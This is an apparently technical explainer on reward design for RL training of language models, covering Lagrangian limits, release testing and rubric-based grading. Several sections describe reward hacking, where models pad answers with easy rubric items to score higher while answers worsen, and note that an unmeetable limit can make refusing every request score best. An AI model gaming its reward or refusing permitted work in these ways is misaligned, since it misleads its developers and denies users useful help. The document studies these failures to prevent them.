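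A softer gate also rewards partly correct answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) multiplies its rewards for good behaviour by *f* × σ(*f*), where *f* is the correctness score and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. A wrong answer still earns nothing for good behaviour, a half-correct one keeps 31% of the reward and a fully correct one 73%. The paper recommends this partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. GRPO never differentiates the reward, so its benefit would come from the intermediate values. These help only if some answers are at least partly correct, and *What Broke & Why* warns that on a very hard task even a soft gate can leave the model with nothing to learn from. Before training, a developer should use the harness to measure how many answers pass each gate. If almost none do, the model needs a lower threshold at first, or a warm-up on partial credit like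 the one Sun and colleagues used for their puzzles.

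## How can a metric be enforced as a limit?

A gate withholds the reward from individual bad responses, but developers often need a limit for the model as a whole, such as allowing security flaws in at most 5% of its answers. The usual way to enforce such a limit is to penalize violations and adjust the penalty during training until the model complies. The developer then chooses a threshold instead of a weight, and "at most 5%" is easier to explain and defend than "a weight of 0.2".

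### What different limits permit

Limits on the same metric can differ a great deal in what they allow:

| Limit | Example | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| On every response | No answer has a flaw | No violations, apart from those the grader misses |
| On an average | Answers average at most 2,000 tokens | Very long answers, if short ones offset them |
| On a rate | At most 5% of answers have a flaw | Many flaws in a few kinds of request, if the others have few |
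| Before release | No flaws in 300 test answers | Any number of flaws during training |

A limit on every response is the safest but the hardest to train for. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for training chat models to be helpful without being harmful, first sets its safety limit this way and then replaces it with a limit on the average across responses. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) explains that a limit on every response is hard to solve for with neural networks because it covers every possible response. A language model gives almost any text some small probability, so training can make a flaw rare but can hardly rule it out.

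A limit on the overall rate allows violations to be concentrated in a few kinds of request. Suppose the coding assistant handles 100 kinds of request equally often. The assistant would meet a 5% limit if one in twenty answers of each kind had a security flaw, but also if every answer to five kinds had one and the rest had none. A developer can prevent this for the most important kinds of request by setting a separate limit for each, though each limit then needs enough graded answers of its own.

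Averaging graded scores also lets harmless responses compensate for harmful ones. Safe RLHF uses a "cost" that is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Three responses with costs of −4, −4 and +6 have an average below zero, so they meet a limit of zero although one of them is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". Near the end of training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe. With the paper's own method, which counts every negative cost as zero, only a few unsafe responses per batch remained. Requiring the average of these adjusted costs to be zero is equivalent to the strict limit, because no response may then be harmful. Another method, RAD, limits the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, according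 to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

If each response is scored 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the average score is the share of responses that break the rule, and an especially safe answer cannot offset a harmful one.

### Raising and lowering the penalty

The standard way to train under a limit on an average or a rate is the Lagrangian method. It subtracts a penalty λ, called the multiplier, from the reward of each response that breaks the rule. If *r* is a response's reward and *c* is 1 for a flaw and 0 otherwise, the response's score is

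$$r - \lambda c$$

Training then alternates between two steps. The algorithm first updates the model using these scores, with λ held constant. It then compares the share of flawed answers in the batch with the limit *d* and adjusts the penalty:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{flaw rate} - d)\bigr)$$

The step size η determines how fast the penalty weight λ changes. While the model exceeds the limit, λ rises and flaws are penalized more heavily. Once the model is within the limit, λ falls and can reach zero.

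In the running example, removing security from the weighted sum leaves the tests and the explanation, weighted 0.75 and 0.25 if they keep their three-to-one ratio. The rewards are 0.975 for A, 0.725 for B, 0.625 for C and 0.80 for D, so A, the flawed answer, now has the highest reward. The limit is 5%, the step size is 1 and the penalty starts at 0. The flaw rates below are invented, and the steps are much larger than in real training. The table shows how A's advantage would change if the same four answers came up each time.

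| Update | Penalty λ | Advantage of A | Flaw rate in batch | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.51 | 25% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | +0.65 | 27% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.42 | −1.30 | 28% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.65 | −1.63 | 15% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 | −1.66 | 4% | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.74 | −1.66 | 2% | 0.71 |

In the first update, the new penalty λ is 0 + (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.20. A's advantage turns negative only once λ exceeds about 0.26, so 0.20 is too small to outweigh A's good tests and explanation, and flaws keep spreading. By the fifth update the model meets the limit and the penalty starts to fall, but by then it is far above 0.26. This overshoot is common because the penalty keeps rising until violations have dropped. A smaller step size reduces the overshoot but leaves the model in violation for longer.

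The harness should also record the value of λ at each stage of training, because total rewards from different stages can't be compared without it. A's score drops from 0.975 in the first update to 0.225 in the fifth because the penalty changes, although the answer is the same.

### Learned and fixed penalties

Researchers were using such multipliers in reinforcement learning by 2018, for example in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, which lists choosing the penalty by hand as one of the alternatives. The approach reached language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF and with Moskovitz and colleagues' *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, which sets thresholds for the separate parts of a combined reward.

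Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each response as safe or unsafe. They trained one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, and applied the limit to the predicted harm. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on their test prompts, and human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful. The multiplier was only part of the reason, because each round also used newly labelled responses, and from the second round the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

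Their comparison with fixed penalties isolates the multiplier's effect better. They tried penalties of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The lowest two favored helpfulness at the expense of safety, and the highest three did the reverse. Penalties of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but with GPT-4 as the judge, the learned multiplier still did better on both goals.

A learned multiplier is still a weight. If it settled at 0.4, a developer who had guessed 0.4 from the start might get a similar model. The main advantage of learning it is that training finds a suitable value without a separate run for each guess, and adjusts that value as the model changes. A high reward can also still make up for a flaw in an individual answer. At λ = 0.4, a flawed answer scores higher overall than one without the flaw if its reward is more than 0.4 higher. Some developers prefer the simplicity of a constant, and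 *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

### Several limits in GRPO

Safe RLHF trains with PPO, an older method that uses an additional model to estimate the expected reward. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Lagrangian method to GRPO. It scores each response 1 if it violates a limit and 0 if it doesn't, so a threshold of 0.01 allows violations in at most 1% of responses. Each limit has its own multiplier.

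In GRPO, if the developer subtracts the penalties before normalizing the total, every multiplier affects the standard deviation that the algorithm divides by. Raising the penalty for one violation therefore changes the influence of the reward and of all the other limits.

The running example shows the effect. C and D are both free of flaws, so the security penalty should not affect how strongly training prefers D to C. The table gives the difference between their advantages:

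| Security penalty λ | D's lead over C, adding first | D's lead over C, normalizing first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 0.20 | 2.61 | 1.37 |
| 0.42 | 1.87 | 1.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.37 |

When the penalty is added before normalization, D's lead almost doubles and then falls to little more than half its original size. Normalizing the reward and the violations separately and then combining the advantages, as GDPO does with rewards, keeps the lead constant. Girgis and colleagues also normalize before combining. They make the weights of the reward and all the limits add up to 1, so a heavier security weight reduces the reward's influence only by a known amount.

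They first compared the two orders in a simple grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while spending at most 1% of the time on lava and at most 1% low on battery. When the penalties were added before normalization, both violation rates quickly dropped to nearly zero and stayed there, and the agent reached the goal less reliably. Even a fixed lava weight of 0.01 almost eliminated contact with lava, probably because GRPO's normalization cancels small weights in groups where no attempt reaches the goal, as it did with the length weights. When the terms were normalized separately before being added, the violation rates rose towards the limits.

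### Results for driving and mathematics

For a more realistic test, Girgis and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to plan routes for a self-driving car. They required it to meet each of three limits in 99% of cases, which were to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction. The reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. The benchmark's overall score multiplies the scores for these qualities by the results of several safety checks, so a single violation reduces it to zero. The first four columns of results come from real driving scenes and the last from synthetic scenes in which the car starts from a bad position.

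| Training | No at-fault collision | In drivable area | Progress | Overall score | Overall score, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, overall score as reward | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, informed fixed weights, normalizing first | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| GRPO with limits, adding first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
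| GRPO with limits, normalizing first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with limits | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Training directly on the overall score made that score worse. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the score's multiplication, which removes the learning signal whenever the car breaks a rule. Limits helped in either order, but when penalties were added first, the model didn't reach 99% on staying in the drivable area, even in training, although the weight on that limit rose almost to its maximum. The safer driving was also slower. PPO with limits did slightly better in the synthetic scenes, so the evidence for limits is clearer than the evidence for GRPO.

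The second experiment used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Here the reward was for short answers, and correctness was a limit. The required share of correct answers was 75%, 90% or 95%, depending on the size of the model, and 99% of answers had to meet each of two format rules. Correctness on the test problems was as follows:

| Model size (parameters) | Required in training | Limits, normalizing first | Limits, adding first | GDPO |
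|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 71.2% | 64.0% | 62.9% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 80.2% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 88.7% | 73.1% | 76.8% |

The comparison with GDPO is somewhat uneven. The largest model's answers averaged 257 tokens under limits and 127 under GDPO, so GDPO may have balanced length and correctness differently. The two versions with limits aimed at the same thresholds, so comparing them is more informative.

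The multiplier enforces a limit only on the prompts that the model trains on, so the model can miss the limit on new problems, as the table also shows. Girgis and colleagues report that the models met all their thresholds on the training set, but on the test set correctness was about 4, 10 and 6 percentage points below the requirement. The driving model also fell short of 99% on collisions and the drivable area, though its test scenes were deliberately difficult.

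### A token budget

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, apply a single limit to the average length of responses. A limit on the average suits length better than a cap on every response, because olympiad problems need more steps than simple arithmetic. If the budget is *B* tokens, a response of length *L* has the cost

$$c = \max\left(0,\; \frac{L - B}{B}\right)$$

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a 3,000-token response gets a penalty of 0.5 and any response within the budget gets none. The multiplier on this penalty rises if the average response length in the batch exceeds the budget and falls if it doesn't. Short responses therefore help lower the multiplier, but no response gets extra reward for being shorter than the budget.

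When Liu, Zhao and colleagues let the cost go below zero for short responses, the model collapsed early in training into extremely short, useless answers.

They also cap the multiplier. At λ = 3, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens would score 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, less than a short wrong answer, which scores 0. If no response can be longer than $L_{\max}$, the cap that prevents this is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{B}{L_{\max} - B}$$

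For a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000 tokens, the cap is 1.

The method roughly halved the length of responses from DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with little loss of accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO without a budget | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| LACONIC, budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| LACONIC, budget of 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

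Average response length settled near the budget in training but was higher in testing. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, responses averaged 1,556 tokens on the MATH benchmark and 3,976 on the harder AIME problems. A different mix of problems changes the average even if the model's behavior stays the same. The tests also allowed responses of up to 32,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 in training. A developer who has promised customers a certain average cost should therefore train on a mix of requests similar to the customers' own.

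LACONIC adds the length penalty before normalizing and still works well, so this order does not always cause problems. It has only one multiplier, so there are no others to affect.

### How many clean runs a limit needs

The rate measured in a batch is only an estimate. If 5% of a model's answers are flawed, the measured rate in a batch of 64 will often fall anywhere between 2% and 8%. The problem is worse with a limit of 1%, because a model exactly at the limit produces no flaws in about half of such batches, and a single flaw gives a measured rate of 1.6%. The multiplier then moves up and down by chance, but these errors cancel out over many updates if the step size is small.

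Developers can also smooth the estimate. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension of Safe RLHF to images, uses a moving average of the cost. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026), which limits the average number of violations per episode, leaves the multiplier unchanged if no episode has finished since the last update. The same rule makes sense when a security scanner fails, because counting its missing results as "no flaw" would lower the penalty even though the code had not improved.

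Even if the multiplier is well behaved, the final model may still fail to meet the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) makes this criticism of Safe RLHF and proposes a training method that guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the model meets the limit. A simpler safeguard is to test the finished model before release.

Suppose the model has a true flaw rate of *p*. The chance that *n* independent answers are all free of flaws is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

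$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A clean run of 100 answers therefore shows only that the flaw rate is probably below 3%. To support a limit of 1%, the developer needs about 300 clean answers. Each flaw that turns up raises the number:

| Flaws found | Answers needed for a 5% limit | For a 1% limit | For a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 95 | 475 | 4,750 |
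| 2 | 125 | 630 | 6,300 |

A model that only just meets the limit will usually fail this check. A model with a true flaw rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of producing 300 clean answers, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. Developers who want to pass without repeated attempts should therefore train for a much lower flaw rate than the one they intend to certify.

The calculation also depends on how they run the test. The ten answers to a difficult prompt may all be flawed or all be fine, so ten answers to each of 30 prompts don't count as 300 independent tests. The prompts should be new to the model and resemble real use. Repeating the check on many versions of the model also weakens it. If ten versions all have a true flaw rate of 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The bound applies only to flaws that the scanner detects. If it catches 80% of all flaws, a detected rate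 of 1% means an actual rate of 1.25%.

### Choosing the threshold

Some thresholds come from outside the training process, such as a response time in a contract or a computing budget. For others, the developer has to find a value that is strict enough to matter but that the model can still meet. The developer can sensibly start by measuring the untrained model with the harness. If 25% of its answers have flaws, the developer could begin with a limit of 15% and tighten it in stages. Girgis and colleagues suggest gradual tightening as future work.

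The results on GSM8K suggest leaving a margin for new prompts. The three-billion-parameter model had to reach 90% in training to get 80% in testing. The margin will differ between tasks, so the developer has to measure it.

The grader's errors also limit how low the measured rate can go. If the scanner wrongly flags 2% of safe programs, even a model that writes only safe programs would have a measured flaw rate of 2% and could not meet a limit of 1%. In Safe RLHF, the model that predicted harm agreed with the human safety labels 95.6% of the time in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. Enforcing a very strict limit on such a grader's verdicts mostly trains the model to avoid whatever the grader mistakes for harm.

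When a metric is a poor guide at high values, a developer can set the threshold at the point where it stops being useful, which Moskovitz and colleagues call a proxy point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to find it. The developer trains several models on the metric alone, plots each one's score against a more trustworthy measure of quality, and notes the score at which quality stops rising. The lowest of these scores becomes the threshold. This requires a trustworthy measure and extra training runs, but it gives the developer a reason for choosing that threshold.

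### Limits that the model cannot meet

If the model cannot meet a limit, the multiplier λ keeps rising. With a measured rate stuck at 2%, a limit of 1% and a step size of 1, λ grows by 0.01 at every update and reaches 10 after a thousand updates. The penalty for a flaw is then ten times the highest possible reward, which leaves little incentive to write useful code. Refusing every request may score best, because an empty answer has no security flaw.

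A cap on the multiplier prevents this extreme but leaves the limit unmet. In Constrained GRPO the weights add up to 1, so an unattainable limit can take almost all of the weight. Girgis and colleagues warn that progress on the other limits may then stop, so they chose lower correctness thresholds for their smaller models.

Limits that are attainable one at a time can also be hard to meet together. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that adding limits may split the acceptable policies into separate regions with no gradual path between them. The model can then get stuck in a region where it breaks no rules but cannot do its main task. To address this, the paper adds a minimum success rate as another limit and uses the ordinary, more detailed reward to guide the model towards it. It also describes an earlier method that automatically relaxes a limit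 if the model has not met it after a set time. For security, a developer would probably prefer to stop the run and look at the failures. If a multiplier keeps rising while the violation rate stays the same, that is a clear sign of a problem with either the limit or the grader.

### After the model meets the limit

One objection to limits is that they remove the incentive to improve further. Once the flaw rate is below 5%, the multiplier falls, and when the multiplier reaches zero, the algorithm stops penalizing flaws. If flawed programs earn slightly higher rewards, flaws will become more common again until they reach 5%. In the grid world, the agent's violations likewise rose to the permitted rate.

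Once LACONIC's multiplier is zero, its training is ordinary GRPO, which rewards only correct answers. Dai and colleagues saw a similar effect in their third round, when the model was already fairly safe and training put more emphasis on helpfulness. Developers usually want this shift for metrics such as length. Security flaws are never desirable, so for them the developer can set a lower limit or keep a reward for security alongside the limit.

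*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a metric can serve as a reward and a limit at once. Its method, PALU, makes answers as short as possible while requiring a minimum accuracy (80% in the main experiment). PALU replaces the gradually changing multiplier with a switch. If the model answered a question correctly often enough in the previous round, it gets a smaller token budget for that question. Otherwise the budget returns to its maximum. GRPO still rewards correct answers, so accuracy can rise above 80%. On five benchmarks, responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model became 65% shorter, and accuracy improved by 15%.

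The same idea works for security if the developer adds a small permanent penalty alongside the changing one. In the running example, a permanent penalty of 0.30 would keep A's advantage negative even after the multiplier fell to zero.

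## How do rubric verdicts become a grade?

In the running example, a judge scores each explanation with a single number. It gave answer A's explanation 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 on three readings, and a developer cannot tell from these scores what the judge found missing on the first reading. A rubric replaces the single number with smaller decisions that the developer can check one at a time. The developer must then combine these decisions into one grade, and the rule for combining them can determine whether training improves the answers or makes them worse.

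### From a metric to criteria

The developer first names the behaviour that the metric is meant to measure. "Explanation quality" could refer to tone, length or technical depth. For the customer-records request, suppose it means that a user who did not write the program can run it and understand it. The developer splits this into criteria, gives each one a weight, and decides whether a program or a judge will check it:

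| Number | Criterion | Weight | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives an example call that runs | 4 | Program |
| 2 | States correctly what happens if no customer matches | 3 | Program |
| 3 | Describes the steps in the order the code performs them | 2 | Judge |
| 4 | Explains every technical term | 1 | Judge |
| 5 | Describes a feature that the program lacks | −2 | Judge |

Criterion 5 is a penalty, so a "yes" lowers the grade. The usual grade is the normalized weighted sum:

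$$r = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". Dividing by the sum of the positive weights gives a perfect response a score of 1, however many criteria the rubric has. The clip turns negative totals into 0. The four explanations could receive these verdicts:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
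| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 10/10 = 1.0 |
| D | No | No | Yes | No | No | 2/10 = 0.2 |

The grades are the same as before, but a developer can now see that D's explanation lists the steps without telling the user how to run the program.

### Writing criteria and choosing who checks them

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at the data company Surge AI write criteria for training. Their first rule is to make each criterion the smallest unit that still means something. The usual advice, that each criterion should test one thing, produces fragments when taken literally. Criterion 1, for example, could be split into "names the function", "gives an argument" and "shows the output", and an example that doesn't run could satisfy all three.

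Their second rule is to write for the user's intent. In their example, a user who fluently summarizes a Spanish economics article asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric that takes the request at face value would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. The experts read several model responses and restate what the user wants and why before they write criteria.

The third rule is to test each criterion on the judge. The expert grades a response by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged the words "his heart". The expert fixed this by defining poetic alliteration in the criterion. For factual criteria, the experts include the correct answer so the judge doesn't have to recall it.

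*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for choosing between a program and a judge. If a response contains a value that a program can compare with a known target, a language model extracts the value and the program does the comparison. A judge assesses everything else. For criterion 2, the model would extract the explanation's claim about a missing customer, and a program would compare it with what the code returns.

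The extracting model must not see the correct value, because it might copy that instead of the one in the response. Yu and colleagues work with questions about images, and for a similar reason they hide the image from the grader, which could otherwise answer the question itself. They tested these precautions on ordinary responses and on responses built to earn undeserved credit:

| Set-up | Correct grading, ordinary responses | False credit, no final answer | False credit, adversarial responses |
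|---|---|---|---|
| All precautions | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Grader sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Grader sees the correct values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy hardly differs on ordinary responses, so testing only on those would not have shown the benefit. The differences in false credit are modest, but training can reinforce the same grading error many times.

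### Separate verdicts or one overall rating

The developer can also let the judge combine the criteria into a grade. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a formula computes the weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10.

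"Rubrics as Rewards" had language models write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, using a reference answer as a guide. Each criterion was labeled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In the explicit version, these labels had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The paper then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the judge.

The overall rating gave the best results. Training on it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench (5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria) and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond (a science test), compared with training on ratings made without a rubric. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20% to 26% is a 30% gain. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weighted sums easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune.

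A smaller experiment shows where the benefit comes from. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, using an overall rating in every case:

| What the judge had in view | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
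| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

About two thirds of the total gain came from giving the judge a reference answer, before any rubric was involved. The details of the rubric mattered less. In another comparison, full rubrics and rubrics without pitfalls both scored 37.2%, while rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question.

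Gunjal and colleagues word each pitfall positively, so that a response earns points for avoiding it. In GRPO this gives the same advantages as a negative weight, unless the clip takes effect. But in the running example, an empty explanation would earn 2 of 12 points for not describing a missing feature. Those points matter if the grade must also meet a fixed threshold.

One weakness of HealthBench as a test of these methods is that it awards points for meeting criteria, much as the training reward does, and the judge used in training also graded the main comparison. A model could meet more criteria while giving less helpful answers. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions are multiple-choice, but the gain there was much smaller.

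### A higher score and a worse answer

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions, usually with 20 to 30 criteria each, and used the weighted sum of the criterion scores as the reward. It then scored the model on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did no grading during training, judged both.

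| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

The figures for trained models are averages over three runs. With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points and appropriateness fell by more than half. A developer who tracked only coverage would have seen steady progress. Much of the drop in appropriateness came early. When the researchers repeated the training and saved the model along the way, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

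One test prompt reads "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which warns against a wordy referral that could distract the user from seeking care. The model trained with ProRubric replied with 5,277 characters and met both.

The paper attributes the decline to compensation. A rubric may give similar weights to a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water, but only the first takes much clinical reasoning. The model can therefore raise its score with the least effort by adding easy items, which make the important advice harder to find.

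### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric, short for protocol-level rubrics, changes the unit of scoring. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups that match the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency, planning tests and advising on next steps. A group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

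Here $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion *i* or, for a penalty, avoids the fault. $W_k$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in group *k*.

The language model also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a *failure clause*, a condition under which the group gets no credit, regardless of what else the response contains. During training, the judge reads the description and gives one verdict for the whole group.

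For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Weight | Fails if the answer, for example, |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing an emergency | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | mentions only harmless explanations |
| Expected examination and tests | 36 | omits scans of both painful regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | uses jargon without explaining it |

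Grouping changes how much the model gains from improving on one criterion. Suppose a group has five criteria of equal weight and the model meets each of them independently. In a weighted sum, each criterion is always worth a fifth of the group's weight. In the grouped version, a small improvement on one criterion counts only in responses where the other four hold. If the model meets each of those half the time, all four hold in about 6% of responses (0.5⁴), and the improvement is worth less than a third of what it would be in the sum. If the model meets each 90% of the time, all four hold in about 66% of responses, and the improvement is worth more than three times as much as in the sum. The model therefore gains much more from completing a nearly complete group than from meeting easy criteria scattered across groups.

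### Which change made the difference?

The researchers varied one part of the method at a time:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, revised weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating, original criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
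| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric, each group graded from 0 to 3 | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric, all criteria in one group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, no more than runs of the same method typically differ. Partial credit within groups did about as well as all-or-nothing verdicts, so requiring every criterion in a group to hold doesn't seem essential.

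One overall rating did as well as ProRubric and needed no rewriting. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave a similar result, with appropriateness of 47.6 for the overall rating, 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the weighted sum. This agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' preference for implicit aggregation. One possible reason is that a judge who reads the whole answer can lower the rating for a serious omission by more than any fixed weight would.

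Changing the criteria and their weights did not help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalized needless tests, but still added up the verdicts. A shorter length limit made answers 42% shorter but did not help either. The answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may still be part of the problem.

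With a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, appropriateness stayed close to its original level under both rewards, but coverage rose by less than two points. With a medium penalty, the weighted sum still performed badly, scoring 27.7 on coverage and 27.9 on appropriateness. ProRubric scored 30.5 and 48.0 with the same penalty, which some developers might prefer to its results without one.

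The training data do not explain the decline. When the researchers trained the model to imitate answers that had scored well on the same kind of rubric, without reinforcement learning, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. This was the best result on the medical measures. But the eight-billion-parameter model trained this way lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, where ProRubric gained 7.

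The result also held when two judges compared whole answers without seeing a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they reached a clear decision. They disagreed about ProRubric, with one choosing the untrained model in 33% of decided pairs and the other in 80%. All these judges are language models. On HealthBench's test of agreement with physicians, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62, slightly below the average physician's 0.65.

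### Testing a reward before training

A developer can detect some of these incentives without training a model. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in specific ways, and measured how each edit changed the reward on a scale of 100 points:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | ProRubric | One overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
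| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Rephrasing should not affect the reward, so changes of about one point mean little. Under the weighted sum, a model that deleted its key advice and named one more item would gain about six points overall, if the two effects add up. Grouping removed the reward for naming items, and the failure clauses penalized the needless test.

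None of the rewards fell by much when the key advice was missing. One likely reason is that many of the untrained model's answers already failed the relevant group, so the missing advice could not lower their reward further. The test would be more informative if the developer also applied it to good answers.

The edits also help explain why ProRubric's appropriateness stayed below the untrained model's. Adding relevant material that no criterion required raised the weighted sum by 22.7 points, three times as much as naming an item. In a further test on 35 medical prompts, added material raised the weighted sum by 41.4 points and ProRubric's reward by 48.8. ProRubric therefore still encourages long answers, though with more substance.

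Points earned in some groups can still make up for points lost in another. In the car-accident example, an answer that fails to recognize the emergency but passes the other three groups earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%.

The researchers also added one general criterion to every rubric, that the response should answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric and from 36.7 to 44.1 with the overall rating. Coverage did not fall with the weighted sum or ProRubric. A developer who cares about focus should include a criterion for it in the rubric. The researchers do not count these gains as part of their method, because the added criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria, which makes the test less independent.

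### Essential criteria first

Yu and colleagues prevent an answer from making up for an essential failure with high scores on other criteria. Each criterion is either essential or additional and receives a score from 0 to 1. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum of all the scores. In the car accident example, an answer that missed the emergency would receive zero.

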